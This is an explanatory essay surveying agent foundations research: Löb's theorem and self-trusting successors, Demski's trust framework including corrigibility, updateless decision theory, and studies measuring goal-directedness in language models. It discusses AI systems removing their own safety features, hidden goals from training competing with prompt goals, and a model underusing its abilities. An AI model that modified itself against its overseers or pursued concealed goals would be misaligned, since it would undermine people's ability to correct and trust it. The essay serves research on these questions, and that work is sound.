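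The argument for deconfusion is more ambitious. Its supporters say that people are as confused about agency as they once were about infinity or electromagnetism, and that nobody can expect to align advanced AI while this lasts. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to send a rocket to the Moon without calculus or Newton's physics. However, the argument doesn't require the research to produce a formula. Demski has said he doesn't believe there is one true decision theory to be found. He works on the foundations because he is still confused, and because AI safety looks fairly hopeless to him while people are this confused.

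The last two arguments require what Rice and Manheim call a precise theory, one that people can build further theories on. In their example, economists with a precise theory could start with what individuals want, derive how markets behave, and from that derive inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like a helpful analogy, useful on its own but not as a base for other theories.

Rice and Manheim use logic to separate precise specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, well enough to be satisfied, how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes this true of at least one advanced system:

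∃x P(x)

Prediction requires a theory that makes it true of all of them, including systems whose internal workings nobody can read:

∀x P(x)

Prediction is much harder to achieve, but it may have a later deadline. A theory for building an AI from the ground up has to be ready before developers choose their design, and the leading developers have already chosen neural networks. Unless they switch to another design, that theory is already too late. A theory that could predict any agent would work on neural networks even after developers had trained them. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the research for this reason, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth does. He hopes for something like statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how a gas behaves without tracking each molecule.

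Critics doubt that anyone will find a precise theory. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise for others to build on, and Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Shah also thinks an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a real system to help align it. The steps add up quickly. If four assumptions have to hold, and each independently has an 80% chance, the chance that they all hold is

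0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

Richard Ngo objects to the deconfusion argument on the grounds that machine learning research on safety also clarifies concepts, so theory may not be the best way to do it. Dai worries that progress on the foundations could help people build more capable AI, and he has given this as a reason for no longer working on decision theory. If he is right, work on the theory could make superhuman self-modifying AI arrive sooner, before the theory is finished.

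The deconfusion argument best supports starting early, because researchers can use a clearer concept as soon as they have it. The value of precise specification depends on researchers finishing it in time and then persuading developers to switch.

### A theory of agents that already exist

Some people in agent foundations don't think of their subject as preparation for the future. One of them describes it as the study of real agents today, including people, animals and, to some degree, markets, large organisations and language models. On this view, theorists have mostly studied ideal agents because the mathematics for messier ones doesn't exist yet. Ideal agents also matter because real ones might come to resemble them by reflecting on and removing their own inconsistencies.

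A mathematician in another part of AI safety defends the field differently. The mathematician imagines alignment problems arriving in waves, with people facing each wave only if they survive the one before. Intuition may be enough for the first few, but after that people may need abstract mathematics, as physicists did when they began to study very small things. This is a version of the argument that later is too late, and it depends on the same guesses about lead times. The claim about existing agents is easier to check, because if the theory covers markets and language models, we should be able to learn something about them from it.

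### Trust in four directions

Demski's work on trust is the clearest attempt to connect distant agents with present ones. Written as a formula, his condition for agent A to trust agent B is roughly that, for every change m that A could make to B,

E_A[U_A | B stays as it is] ≥ E_A[U_A | A makes change m]

Here U_A is the value that A places on each outcome, and E_A is the average value A expects given its own beliefs. A and B can be the same agent at different times, or a person and a machine. Demski has four uses for results of this kind:

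- **AI to AI.** An AI that trusts itself has no motive to strip out its own safety features or leave them out of a successor. This is the original problem of self-modification.
- **Human to AI.** People need to know when they would be justified in leaving an AI's decisions alone.
- **AI to human.** This is Demski's model of corrigibility.
- **Agent to agent.** The general case is a test for theories of rational choice. If an agent that follows a theory would choose to stop following it, there may be something wrong with the theory.

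One theorem could in principle apply to all four. Suppose someone proved that A should trust B whenever A has a certain kind of evidence that B shares A's goals and knows more than A does. An AI could use the result to approve a successor in 2040, and a hospital could use it this year to decide how far to rely on a diagnostic model.

However, a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, the theorem that Demski proved with Hsia and Rapoport covers an agent that has coherent beliefs and knows all their logical consequences, and no hospital meets those conditions. An agent considering its future self can also assume that they both want the same thing, whereas people dealing with an AI are trying to find out whether it wants what they want.

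Demski thinks theorists could completely solve the case of agents with limited computing power and still learn little about when people should trust AI. People are unsure what they value, disagree with each other, and may not share the AI's concepts. He wants to add these complications to the theory. In a project for MATS, he represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one reasoner that uses logical induction and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

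Some recent changes bring the theory closer to ordinary systems. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) explains that his first paper on trust treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always worked and whose effects the agent knew in advance. His next paper, *Communication & Trust*, assumes instead that any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. For a household robot, that could include carrying a full bucket of water past its charger. Demski calls this an incremental improvement, but it means the theory no longer applies only to agents with a special ability to rewrite themselves.

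### Has the theory predicted anything?

One critic argued that agent foundations researchers try to explain ordinary agents by reasoning about extreme intelligence, much as string theorists try to explain ordinary particles by reasoning about extreme energies. The critic asked for testable predictions about current or near-future AI, and took the persistent lack of them as a sign that the ideal models are irrelevant to real systems.

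The other researcher in this exchange replied that most work in the field, including Demski's and Wentworth's, is not done by imagining ideal superintelligences. The reply, which may be a fair correction, did not include a prediction.

Another defender did offer one, based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs. The defender had guessed that language models approximate this ideal when they pick up a pattern from the text in front of them. If so, a model should be fairly good at continuing sequences generated by random programs without any special training, and apparently it is. The defender also mentioned Peter Bloem's result that models predict ordinary text better if they are first trained on a similar task.

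The theory has therefore predicted something, but its defender called the evidence very loose, and anyone who thought language models were simply good at spotting patterns might have made the same guess. Researchers could run a sharper test. The theory puts a limit on an ideal predictor's total error, and the limit rises with the length of the shortest program that describes the source of the data, so they could check whether a language model's errors rise in the same way. Even a perfect match would be evidence about learning, and would provide very little evidence about trust or self-modification, because a Solomonoff predictor makes no choices and has no successors.

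Others think it is a mistake to ask for predictions. Nobody tests arithmetic or probability theory the way they would test a theory of gravity, because people use these subjects to organise what they know about everything else. That seems right, but a tool still has to be useful to somebody. Insurers use probability theory every day, whereas Dewey doubted that AI developers would get much use out of MIRI's work.

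Demski is trying to find such a use before the theory is finished. In a more speculative line of his research, described on the MATS page, he guesses what practical advice would follow from a mature theory of trust and turns the guesses into ideas for machine learning experiments. By January 2026 he had written up some of these ideas and found someone interested in trying them. If the experiments make language models safer in ways that machine learning researchers would not have thought of, the critics will have the kind of example they asked for.

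## Whether Löb's theorem limits the agents that will be built

Language models act without first requiring a proof. If the Löbian obstacle limits only agents that require one, people may never have to solve it. It matters much more if it is one form of a difficulty that any agent has in trusting a successor. Looking at exactly where a proof-based agent gets stuck helps show which is true.

### The dam and its replacement computer

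Suppose a computer controls the gates of a dam. Its goal, G, is that the town below stays dry. It reasons within a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that covers ordinary arithmetic and some facts about the river. It takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b keeps the town dry, written b → G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this kind of agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

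The dam's owners now offer the computer a replacement that runs a thousand times faster. The replacement has the same goal, the same system T and the same rule about acting only on proofs. Installing it is an action, so the old computer must first prove that installing it keeps the town dry.

The old computer can't get this proof by checking every action the replacement will take, because the replacement will find proofs that the old one has no time to find. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that any theory of trust must allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's actions.

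The old computer does know one general fact, which is that the replacement will do b only if T proves b → G. To approve the replacement, it therefore needs every statement of this form:

(T proves b → G) → (b → G)

This means only that T's proofs about the dam are reliable, which seems trivial to a person. But by Löb's theorem, if T is consistent, it can prove such a statement only for actions that it already proves safe. For example, opening every gate at once would flood the town. T can't prove that this action is safe, so it also can't prove that if it proves the action safe, then the action is safe. The old computer therefore can't rule out that its replacement might prove the action safe, so the replacement isn't installed.

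Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes the same problem in a case without self-modification. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant uses T and makes no mistakes, but it still has to check the proof line by line before acting on A, even though it knows the check will succeed. The machine can't fully trust itself either. It may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, but it can't act on A on that basis, even if the proof of A would be too long to write down.

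### Why the theorem holds

Write □C for "T proves C". The proof of Löb's theorem uses four facts about T:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves C, then T proves □C, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation and T can carry it out.
- **Distribution.** T proves that if □(C → D) and □C, then □D.
- **Positive introspection.** T proves □C → □□C, which means roughly that T knows about necessitation.
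- **Self-reference.** For any C there is a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then C". T proves that L is equivalent to □L → C.

Now suppose that T proves □C → C, the claim that C is true if T proves it.

1. Since L is equivalent to □L → C, T proves □L → □(□L → C).
2. By distribution, T proves □L → (□□L → □C).
3. By positive introspection, T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □C.
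4. T also proves □C → C, by our supposition, so it proves □L → C.
5. But □L → C is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By necessitation T proves □L, and with step 4 it proves C.

So T can prove "if T proves C, then C" only when it also proves C. If C is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

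Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed, so a limit on computing power doesn't by itself exempt an agent from the theorem.

### Trust that runs out

The old computer could approve a replacement that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be arithmetic plus the facts about the river. Let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. If the owners start with a computer that uses T₃, its line of successors looks like this:

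| Computer | Acts on proofs in | Strongest system it can accept in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | T₂ |
| Its successor | T₂ | T₁ |
| The next | T₁ | T₀ |
| The last | T₀ | None on the list |

The last computer can still run the dam, but it can't approve a replacement that reasons as well as it does. In general, a computer that starts with Tₙ can have n generations of successors, and each can prove less than the one before, even if it runs on better hardware.

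This may not matter much in practice. Christiano thinks early work on self-modification has to cover tens of changes at most, and T₃₀ is easy to write down. An agent would use up the list faster if it also moved down a step each time it relied on its own later reasoning. At one step a second, a million steps would last less than twelve days, but the owners could start with a googol of steps, which would last longer than the dam.

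The computer chooses a weaker machine over an exact copy of itself, even though the copy would run the dam at least as well. So something is wrong with the standard it uses to judge successors, and that standard may lead to other mistakes too.

### Ways round the obstacle, and their costs

The crudest fix is to add an exception that lets the computer install any machine with the same goal, system of logic and rule. This works, but it gives the computer no reason to think the machine is safe, and it doesn't cover a successor with a better system of logic.

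Weaver considers a slightly subtler exception, which lets the machine accept "T proves A" in place of A. He finds two cases where this isn't enough. In the first, the machine needs A to hold for every number n, and it may be able to prove that T proves each case but not that every case is true. In the second, the machine can prove "either A is true, or T proves A". Either half alone would permit the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either one, so it does nothing.

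Yudkowsky and Herreshoff got further with a method called parametric polymorphism. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. It also adds the axiom that if κ is above zero and T proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1.

The dam computer now acts only if it can prove that the town will stay dry for the next κ days. Suppose that tomorrow its replacement proves that some plan will keep the town dry for κ days. From this, the old computer can infer only that the town will stay dry for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If it can also prove that the town will stay dry today, it has proved the κ days it needs. It can therefore approve a replacement that uses the same system, and the replacement can later approve its own successor in the same way.

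In a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one reader took this to be another list that must run out, and expected some later agent to discover that κ was too small. Another participant replied that these agents never discover anything about κ and can always approve a successor like themselves.

However, the goal has to divide into time steps, as "keep the town dry" does and "build a second dam one day" does not. Goals with no date also create the opposite danger, known as the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its successors without limit can decide not to start on the second dam today, because tomorrow's version will either start on it or have proved that a later version will. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever builds the dam. A good rule therefore has to avoid both too much trust and too little.

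Agents of this kind also don't look for the best available plan. Some accept any action they can prove good enough, and others, known as meliorizers, look for an improvement on a fallback plan. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that a meliorizer can approve similar successors if it can prove certain basic facts about its environment. The paper's example is an environment whose causes and effects are arranged in a particular way. An economy very probably doesn't have this structure, and it is hard to say whether a river does.

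Weaver's own proposal changes the condition for acting. It permits a machine to act on sentences that are "assertible", his term for having a perfect rational justification. The machine can always infer "A is assertible" from A, but no axiom lets it infer A from "A is assertible". With suitable axioms, the system proves that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. The machine could then rely on an assistant that uses the same system.

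The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" doesn't produce a paradox here because Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that either a statement or its negation must hold. Suppose the sentence is true. Then it isn't assertible, but the machine can also infer from the sentence that it is assertible, which is a contradiction. So the sentence is false. In ordinary logic it would follow that the sentence *is* assertible, which would lead to further contradictions. Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow that step.

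Doing without that assumption is one drawback. A larger one is that the machine can never infer "the town will stay dry" from "it is assertible that the town will stay dry". Weaver does prove that, if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, his system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. This can reassure the people who build the machine, but the machine can't draw the same conclusion about itself without running into Löb's theorem again.

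Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, drops one of the conditions in the proof, positive introspection, which says that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Most of the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief include this condition, and Löb's theorem follows once the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves. The standard logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Together with Löb's theorem, this assumption implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. Without positive introspection, Ahrenbach's agents don't always know whether they know something, and they believe a thing only if it seems possible to them that they know it.

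A proof-based agent can't do this, because any formal system with ordinary arithmetic proves □C → □□C. Ahrenbach's logics are for agents with a looser kind of knowledge, but the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" creates a problem for them. If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know it, which is what the sentence states. This proves the sentence, and in Ahrenbach's logics the agent knows every theorem, so the agent must also know this one, which is a contradiction.

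Logicians call this the knower paradox, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's soundness proofs work only if his logics contain no such sentence, yet he argues that any human-like agent must be able to handle such sentences. The paradox doesn't apply to beliefs, because his logics don't assume that beliefs are true. But an agent that can't assume its successor's beliefs are true has the same problem the dam computer had at the start.

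### Agents that reason with probabilities

All of these repairs keep something close to the original rule that the agent must be able to prove an action good before taking it. Most theories of rational choice require only that the agent weigh probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing in April 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Armstrong didn't show that a probabilistic agent would approve its successors.

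Probabilities help because the agent can be slightly unsure what its own probabilities are. Take the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the agent knew that its probability was 40%, it could see that the sentence was true and would have to raise the probability to 100%. If it knew that its probability was 60%, it would have to lower it to zero. The agent can avoid this contradiction by giving the sentence a probability very close to 50% and being unsure which side of 50% it is on.

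The dam computer also no longer has to prove that every proof in T is reliable. It can estimate that the replacement's plans will keep the town dry 99.99% of the time, compare that with its own record, and install the replacement. This fits Christiano's view that an agent should treat its own judgment as evidence, which seems right.

A computer that makes such estimates needs a theory of how to make them in limited time. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the agent would have no use for a faster computer. One standard defence of the theory is that a bookmaker can take money for certain from anyone whose odds break its laws. But a bookmaker with a faster computer can do the same to any slower thinker by betting on the results of long calculations, and losing such a bet doesn't make the slower thinker irrational.

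Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four other researchers published in 2016, therefore sets a weaker standard. It treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market for statements. The prices can be imperfect, as long as no trader with a reasonably simple and quick strategy can keep making money from them without limit. According to Demski and colleagues, an agent that meets this standard has many of the properties it needs to reason about itself.

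Researchers also tried giving probabilistic agents access to "reflective oracles", which let a computation look ahead to the result of any other computation, including itself. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, an invitation to work with him on tiling, points out that nobody seems able to build one. Reflective oracles also break the Vingean principle, since it is easy to trust a successor if you can foresee everything it will do.

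Logical induction doesn't have this fault, but progress from it to a theorem about successors has been slow. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* lists conditions for an agent that maximises expected utility to approve successors like itself. A logical inductor satisfies some of them, but only in the limit of unlimited thinking time. The author warned that the proof might contain serious mistakes.

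### An agent can have other reasons to change itself

Even with Löb's theorem out of the way, an agent may dislike what its later self is going to decide. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid up on heads. Before the toss, being the kind of person who pays is worth

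½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the two best-known theories of rational choice, you should refuse. So an agent that follows either theory and foresees the bet has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays. Its way of making decisions doesn't tile, even though the example involves no proof system.

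Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, is meant to remove the reason to change. The agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, and then does that. Dai produced two versions, which differ in what the agent chooses:

- **UDT 1.0** handles one situation at a time. In situation o, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of E[u | I do a in situation o].
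- **UDT 1.1** handles every situation at once. The agent adopts the policy π, a complete list of what to do in each situation, with the highest value of E[u | my policy is π].

Here u is the agent's utility, and E is always an average over the beliefs it started with.

Dai developed UDT 1.1 because an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask the agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of doing so, tell it that this is the second try and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the other press is red with probability q, green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars and red is worth 5q. It presses red when q is above two-thirds, so it can end up pressing red twice and getting only $5. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green twice.

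### The 2025 theorems

For UDT 1.1, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport can prove tiling in a few lines. Take any policy that involves self-modification. Perhaps a robot will use a soldering iron on its own circuits to make sure that it pays Omega. Some other policy has the same outward behaviour without the self-modification, because the robot could pretend to use the soldering iron and later pay Omega anyway. Now assume that the world is fair, in the sense that results depend on what an agent does and never on how it thinks. Then the two policies are equally good:

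E[u | self-modifying policy] = E[u | same behaviour without self-modification]

So the agent never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself.

The theorem is correct, but it has little to do with trust, because a single calculation fixes everything the agent will ever do and leaves no later decision for it to trust. Demski and colleagues admit this and add that nobody could build a powerful agent that works out its response to every possible situation in advance.

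An agent using UDT 1.0 makes its decisions as it goes along, so it does have to trust its later self. The quickest way to prove that it will is to assume that it never falls into a trap like the one with the two buttons. Demski and colleagues do this but call the premise a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it amounts to the agent believing its own decisions are good. Their best result replaces this assumption with five narrower ones.

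| Assumption | What it requires | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each change alters what the agent does in exactly one situation, and can't force another change | Retraining a neural network alters its behaviour in a great many situations |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to force it and then taking it anyway | Someone who can read the agent's code may reward only a real commitment |
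| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its method of choosing the best action to do at least as well as the best action would | The agent may not know how good that action is until it has found it |
| Action coordination | The best later action taken alone is also the best to combine with the best present action | The two buttons |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will go on using UDT 1.0 | Hardware fails, and a trained network may follow no rule that anyone could write down |

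In the proof, the agent is considering a change m that would force it to take action f later. Write V for expected utility. Then

V(m) = V(pretend to do m now, do f later)

≤ V(best pair of actions, one now and one later)

≤ V(best action now, followed by whatever I choose later)

= V(best action now)

The top line follows from fairness and limited self-modification. The next line holds because a pair that includes f can't beat the best pair. The step after that uses faith in joint argmax and action coordination, which let the agent count on its later self to do its half of the pair. The last line holds because the agent already knows how it makes decisions, so being told that it will choose in its usual way gives it no new information. "Best action now" covers only actions that leave the agent as it is, so no self-modification can beat the best of them. The agent reaches this conclusion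 without knowing what it will do later, as the Vingean principle requires.

Faith in joint argmax is the most worrying of the five assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A player can be sure of choosing the best move she finds without knowing whether it will win a rook or only save one. Under this assumption, the agent doesn't have to know its later action, but it has to value that action at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski and colleagues think this almost violates the Vingean principle. Christiano's argument for delegation relies on a similar but weaker assumption, that an AI can judge the value of a successor as well as people can.

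*Tiling Without Omniscience* argues that a small failure of this assumption does little harm. The proof uses the assumption once, so an error of at most ε in it makes a self-modification look at most ε better than leaving the agent unchanged. If the dam computer misjudges its later choices by up to $1,000, no self-modification will look more than $1,000 better to it than its other options. It might still make a bad change for an apparent gain of $900, and then make another.

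The proof also relies on the agent calculating expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and others found a way to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction instead. But UDT judges every action by the agent's starting beliefs, and a logical inductor's starting beliefs can be almost anything because it hasn't yet done any reasoning. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* argues more generally that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

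Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had learned whenever that would be to its advantage. Suppose Omega's coin is biased, and you watch some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Above that, the likely loss of $10 outweighs the unlikely gain of $100. UDT already handles this correctly for coins. Nobody has yet made it work for an agent that learns by thinking for longer, partly because it isn't clear what would count as an observation.

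Some limits on self-modification may remain even in a much better theory. Demski and colleagues expect a learning agent to have trouble with permanent changes to itself, because it will never have seen all their consequences.

The 2025 paper's assumption that self-modification always works as intended is a poor fit for neural networks, because people who retrain one rarely know exactly what will change. Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, does not rely on that assumption.

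Demski has also moved somewhat away from UDT. According to MATS, he now gives perfecting decision theory a lower priority and is modelling agents that update on evidence in the ordinary way, because this is closer to what happens at AI companies.

### What is left of the obstacle

Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. When a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* asked him how important the obstacle was, he replied that results based on probability seemed strong enough, and that their solutions looked much less suspicious. He also thought it was a mistake to have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. He would rather prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties and keeps them, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

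He still thinks reasoning like Löb's could matter for cooperation. Suppose two programs that can read each other's code play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of C, each program can find it and will cooperate, so □C → C. C then follows by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that kept the dam computer from trusting its replacement, and both programs cooperate. Critch extended this kind of result to programs with limited resources.

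Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem here with Payor's Lemma, which is that if T proves □(□C → C) → C, then T proves C. Its proof needs neither positive introspection nor a self-referential sentence, so the lemma may work better for agents that are uncertain. This kind of cooperation doesn't require either program to modify itself, so it could arise well before self-modifying AI does. It doesn't apply directly to language models, because nobody can yet prove much from a neural network's weights about what it will do.

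The reader who asked about the obstacle also suggested studying AI whose learning algorithm stays fixed, as it does in current deep learning, and leaving full self-modification for later. Demski answered that if nobody understands what the algorithm produces, we can't rule out its producing an agent with its own views about self-improvement. Such an agent might pursue self-improvement even though the developers had decided to keep the algorithm fixed.

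The series of ever-weaker systems and the need to prove one's own reasoning sound arise only for agents that act on proofs. Nobody builds the most capable AI systems that way, so this part of the problem can probably wait and may never need solving. An exception might be a program that installs software updates only when it has a proof that they are safe, if some updates replace the program itself.

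An agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs still faces the successor problem. It can prefer to replace its own way of making decisions, as the bet with Omega shows, and it has to judge how good its successor's decisions will be without knowing what they are. The 2025 theorems assume away most of that difficulty with a single condition on the agent's estimates, and nobody has shown that a real agent would satisfy it. A language model choosing between two candidates to replace it would need good estimates of this kind, and so would the people deciding whether to accept its choice.

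## Whether current models have goals that can be measured, and protect them

People need to know whether an AI system has goals of its own before they hand alignment research to it. This already matters for today's models, because people let them run programs and send messages without checking every step.

A model that never tries to copy itself onto another computer may not have that goal, or may lack the skill to pursue it. If it lacks the skill, the next model might try. Any claim about a model's goals therefore needs a test that distinguishes them from its abilities.

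People can infer an animal's goals and beliefs from its behaviour fairly well because they already know roughly what animals want. If a dog runs to an unattended plate, it presumably wants food, and its route shows where it believes the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody is sure of either the goals or the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because models readily contradict themselves, and a model that only writes text does nothing else that would show which statement it believes.

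### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The measure quantifies how strongly this suggests that the mouse is after the cheese.

A perfect cheese-seeker would never go the wrong way, so the hypothesis has to allow for mistakes. For each success rate the mouse could have, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, and call this q. The score for a single decision is

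MEG = max_q E[log q(d | s) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here s is what the mouse observes, d is what it does, n is the number of options, and E is an average over the mouse's actual behaviour. MEG measures how much better the most predictive version of the hypothesis predicts the mouse's behaviour than a random guess does. For a series of decisions, MEG is the sum of the terms.

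The best q for this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its predictions score

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess scores log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding the cheese so often is just as unlikely to be an accident. An agent always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

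One of the theorems implies that people can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting years, provided they measure the right things early. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as it does about next week.

Choosing what to measure is difficult, though. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. If nobody thinks to test for the outcome an agent is pursuing, its score will be misleadingly low. The calculation may also be too slow for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues tried it only on small simulations.

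### Do models use the abilities they have?

MEG doesn't distinguish how much an agent wants something from how able it is to get it. A mouse that badly wants cheese but has a weak sense of smell could get the same score as a mouse with a keen nose and little appetite.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by comparing each model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

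goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average of 15 cm, and the model measures the blocks well enough to average 17 cm if it tries. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over random picking out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

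Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block's height was slightly wrong, and the models were told that they could repeat it. In one task they had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In others they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment randomly altered their actions and distracted them with Wikipedia passages. The researchers tested the necessary skills separately, then simulated how well each model would do if it used them fully.

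Most models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

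Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the scores are out of date, but anyone could repeat the method. A more lasting limitation is that it covers only goals set in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may instead be pursuing a goal from its training, such as finishing quickly. A low score could therefore mean that a model is making little effort or that it is strongly pursuing a different goal, which is the possibility that mainly worries safety researchers.

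### Looking for the goal inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) both tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes 7 to 15 squares wide. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time.

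The model's moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more complicated. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as heading right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suspect it had learned from its training text that keys are good to have in games. This is a small example of a tendency from training competing with the goal in the prompt.

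They also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. A probe could identify about 70% of the squares in the maze from the activity just before the model began reasoning. It located the model's position and the goal to within two squares on average. This gave the researchers a rough map of how the model represented the maze.

About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the map had been accurate. A model can therefore pursue a goal quite consistently and still fail because its map is inaccurate.

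But the map isn't a very good account of the model's beliefs, and finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model acts on it. About 87% of the moves were right for the real maze and only 82.5% for the decoded one, so the real maze predicted the model's behaviour better. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the second figure above the first, but this also gave each move more chances to count as right. The researchers then changed the internal activity directly, which altered the model's choices only when they changed every layer of the network at once, at particular points in the text.

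### Is there anything there to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They think a score shows only how well a system fits the formal model chosen to describe it.

Their best argument is about how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. The same behaviour fits all these goals, and a more detailed description is always possible. For example, when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged a target in their simulations from one square to as many as four, the agent headed for the nearest part of it. The agent then looked strongly goal-directed about those squares in particular, although they had rewarded it for reaching any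 square in the target.

Goals are harder to measure when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for a piece of cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse must reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Language models face much the same problem when they interact with people and with each other.

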